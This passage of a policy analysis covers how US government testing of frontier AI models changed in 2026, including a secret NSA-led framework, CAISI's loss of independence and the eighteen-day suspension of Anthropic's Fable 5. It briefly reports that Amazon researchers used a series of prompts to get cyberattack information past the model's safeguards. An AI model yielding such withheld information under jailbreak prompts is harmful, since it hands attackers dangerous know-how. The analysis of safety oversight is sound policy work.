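The order called for a framework for testing new models. The White House finished it on time, by 1 August, and arranged to brief companies three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before the briefing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing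 Framework*.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

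Anyone can confirm that the post is vacant, the web page is missing and the framework is unpublished, but accounts of who ordered these things, and why, come mainly from unnamed people. Some of them may have lost an internal argument, since the Wall Street Journal found officials who resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the President's AI policy and that the administration was working closely together. None of these reports alleges that anyone changed a test result.

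### Who tests models now

The administration's main reason for the changes is national security. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. The security agencies know more about foreign hackers than a civilian standards body does, which matters for models like Mythos. That expertise is a good reason to involve the National Security Agency (NSA), but it does not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

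Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The order he signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so they would barely fit in that time.

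The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a process with three steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
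3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing scheme. The tests that determine whether a model is covered measure only cyber capabilities, so the process could miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

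Several bodies now share the work:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, NSA and the Homeland Security department's cyber agency | Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Advise on both; reportedly oversee senior CAISI officials |
| NIST, CAISI's parent | Advises on the design; CAISI still tests models |
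| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy; no announced role in testing |

The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Nothing in the order requires them to tell Congress or the public.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump gave the group the job of ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If testers had to report to this group, they would be taking bad news to people whose job is to keep American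 companies ahead.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon official show that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The group is not made up entirely of security officials, however, since it includes the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

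### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which it considered safe for the public. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned the White House that people could get around those safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable was supposed to withhold. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the test for that reason. Amazon invests in Anthropic and builds competing models, so its motives are hard to judge.

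Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which follows Politico's account, names Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and four others, none of them from CAISI. Dario Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that did not open up the whole model. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down. A senior White House official later called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

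On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company switched both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The main technical questions were how many kinds of request Amazon's method worked on, whether it gave a user the full abilities of Mythos, and whether it also worked on rival models. Anthropic said other public models had similar weaknesses. CAISI could have tested all of this and, according to Transformer, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet as far as the public knows, the finding that prompted the government's decision came from a company. Fall held technical meetings with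 Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the order.

A better test might not have changed the outcome. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same method, though the basis for this is unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. CAISI could not have found out whether the group had used the method by testing the model. Even a narrow bypass can be dangerous, and officials could reasonably have blocked the model for a few days while somebody checked. Giving Anthropic no details is harder to defend, because the company could then neither fix the problem nor show that the government was wrong.

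Technical work may have mattered more in ending the controls. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the department to restore access, while another official held out for demands closer to Sacks's views. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, lists Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. These concern future conduct, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether Amazon's method still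 worked.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, so it was not singling out Anthropic, although the administration's feud with Anthropic made it easy to suspect a political motive. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's condition that the process be set in law and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

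### Two readings of closeness to the White House

Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's new reporting line could lead officials to alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. A tester who reports to a political office may soften a report without being asked, for much the same reasons as a tester who depends on a developer for access. CAISI's staff know from what happened to Burns that the White House can remove a director within a week.

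Other people think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to the Fable decision, in which the people deciding hardly used CAISI's expertise. An official who works near Cairncross might at least be in the meeting. They have less reason to expect more money, because Congress sets CAISI's budget and the White House can only ask for an increase. There is also little sign yet that the centre's influence has grown. By early November it had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing its own assessments.

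Closeness to the head of government does not by itself explain CAISI's silence. AISI is at least as close as CAISI. Its chief technology officer also advised Keir Starmer, it is due to move into the Prime Minister's department, and no statute protects it. Yet in 2026 it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, an account of its own accident, and a letter containing unwelcome news for the Prime Minister.

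British ministers do not normally choose or dismiss civil servants, which probably helps shield AISI's testers from political pressure. Ministers also have less to lose when AISI criticises a model, because most of the leading developers are American. But much of AISI's freedom depends on custom. Burnham chose to publish the November letter, and a later Prime Minister could keep such a letter private, or tell AISI to stop publishing altogether, without breaking any law on AI.

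### What secrecy costs

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an outside evaluation is meant to tell the public whether a company's claims are sound, which a secret evaluation cannot do. People may suspect that a model passed because the company has friends in the White House, or that the government blocked it because of a grudge. The article accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

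Secrecy also lets companies choose what the public hears. Altman announced that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Another developer whose review went badly could choose not to mention it. Semafor also pointed out a practical problem: a company outside the August briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it.

In a CBS News poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans said government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately. The poll cannot show that secrecy caused this distrust, but an unpublished framework gives people no reason to trust government policy more.

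### What could protect the testers

H.R. 9363 and the broader draft Great American AI Act, parts of which lawmakers have tried to pass separately, would each give CAISI some protection. The table follows the accounts of the two in Roll Call and Transformer:

| Safeguard | H.R. 9363 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Yes | Yes, with a new role licensing auditors |
| Fixed term for the director | None reported | None reported |
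| Duty to publish | None reported | None reported |
| Regular reports to Congress | None reported | None reported |
| Move to another home | A study of moving CAISI to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency in the department | Moves CAISI out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department |

Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for a president to abolish or neglect it, and might help it recruit. But officials could still ignore its advice. Even with such a law, Trump could have given the NSA the job of deciding which models to cover, and Lutnick could have blocked Fable on the basis of Amazon's warning. A stronger law could require a written assessment from CAISI whenever the government restricts a model on technical grounds, or within a few days in an emergency. Officials could overrule the assessment, but they would have to do so on the record.

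A fixed term for the director would give only limited protection against a repeat of what happened to Burns, because American presidents have ignored weaker limits on dismissing officials. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated nobody. The Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. A term would still help a little, because removing a director early would look like a breach of the rules and the President would have to explain it.

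Moving CAISI to another department would change which politician could put pressure on it, but the President could still dismiss that department's head. A move could take the centre out of the Department of Commerce, whose purpose is economic growth. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of War would probably keep more of the test results secret, and it is a large customer for AI.

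A duty to publish results would do more to protect government testers from political pressure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also belongs to a department run by a political appointee, but it publishes its crash-test results. For each AI model, the government could publish which version it tested, for how long, with what access, for which dangers, and what it broadly found. It could withhold the test questions, working methods of attack and intelligence about foreign hackers, as long as it disclosed that it was withholding them. In June 2026, it could have published a finding on how far Amazon's method worked and withheld whatever it knew about China. The duty would have to cover every federal test of a model, because if it applied only to CAISI, a president could avoid it by giving the work to the NSA.

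Someone also has to check that officials do not abuse the security exception. Congress's intelligence committees already handle classified material, so they could receive the full reports by a fixed deadline. Members of Congress did not begin asking why CAISI had stopped publishing until August, about two months after it stopped, and an automatic deadline would have alerted them sooner. A committee controlled by the President's party may not want to embarrass him, so minority members should get the reports at the same time.
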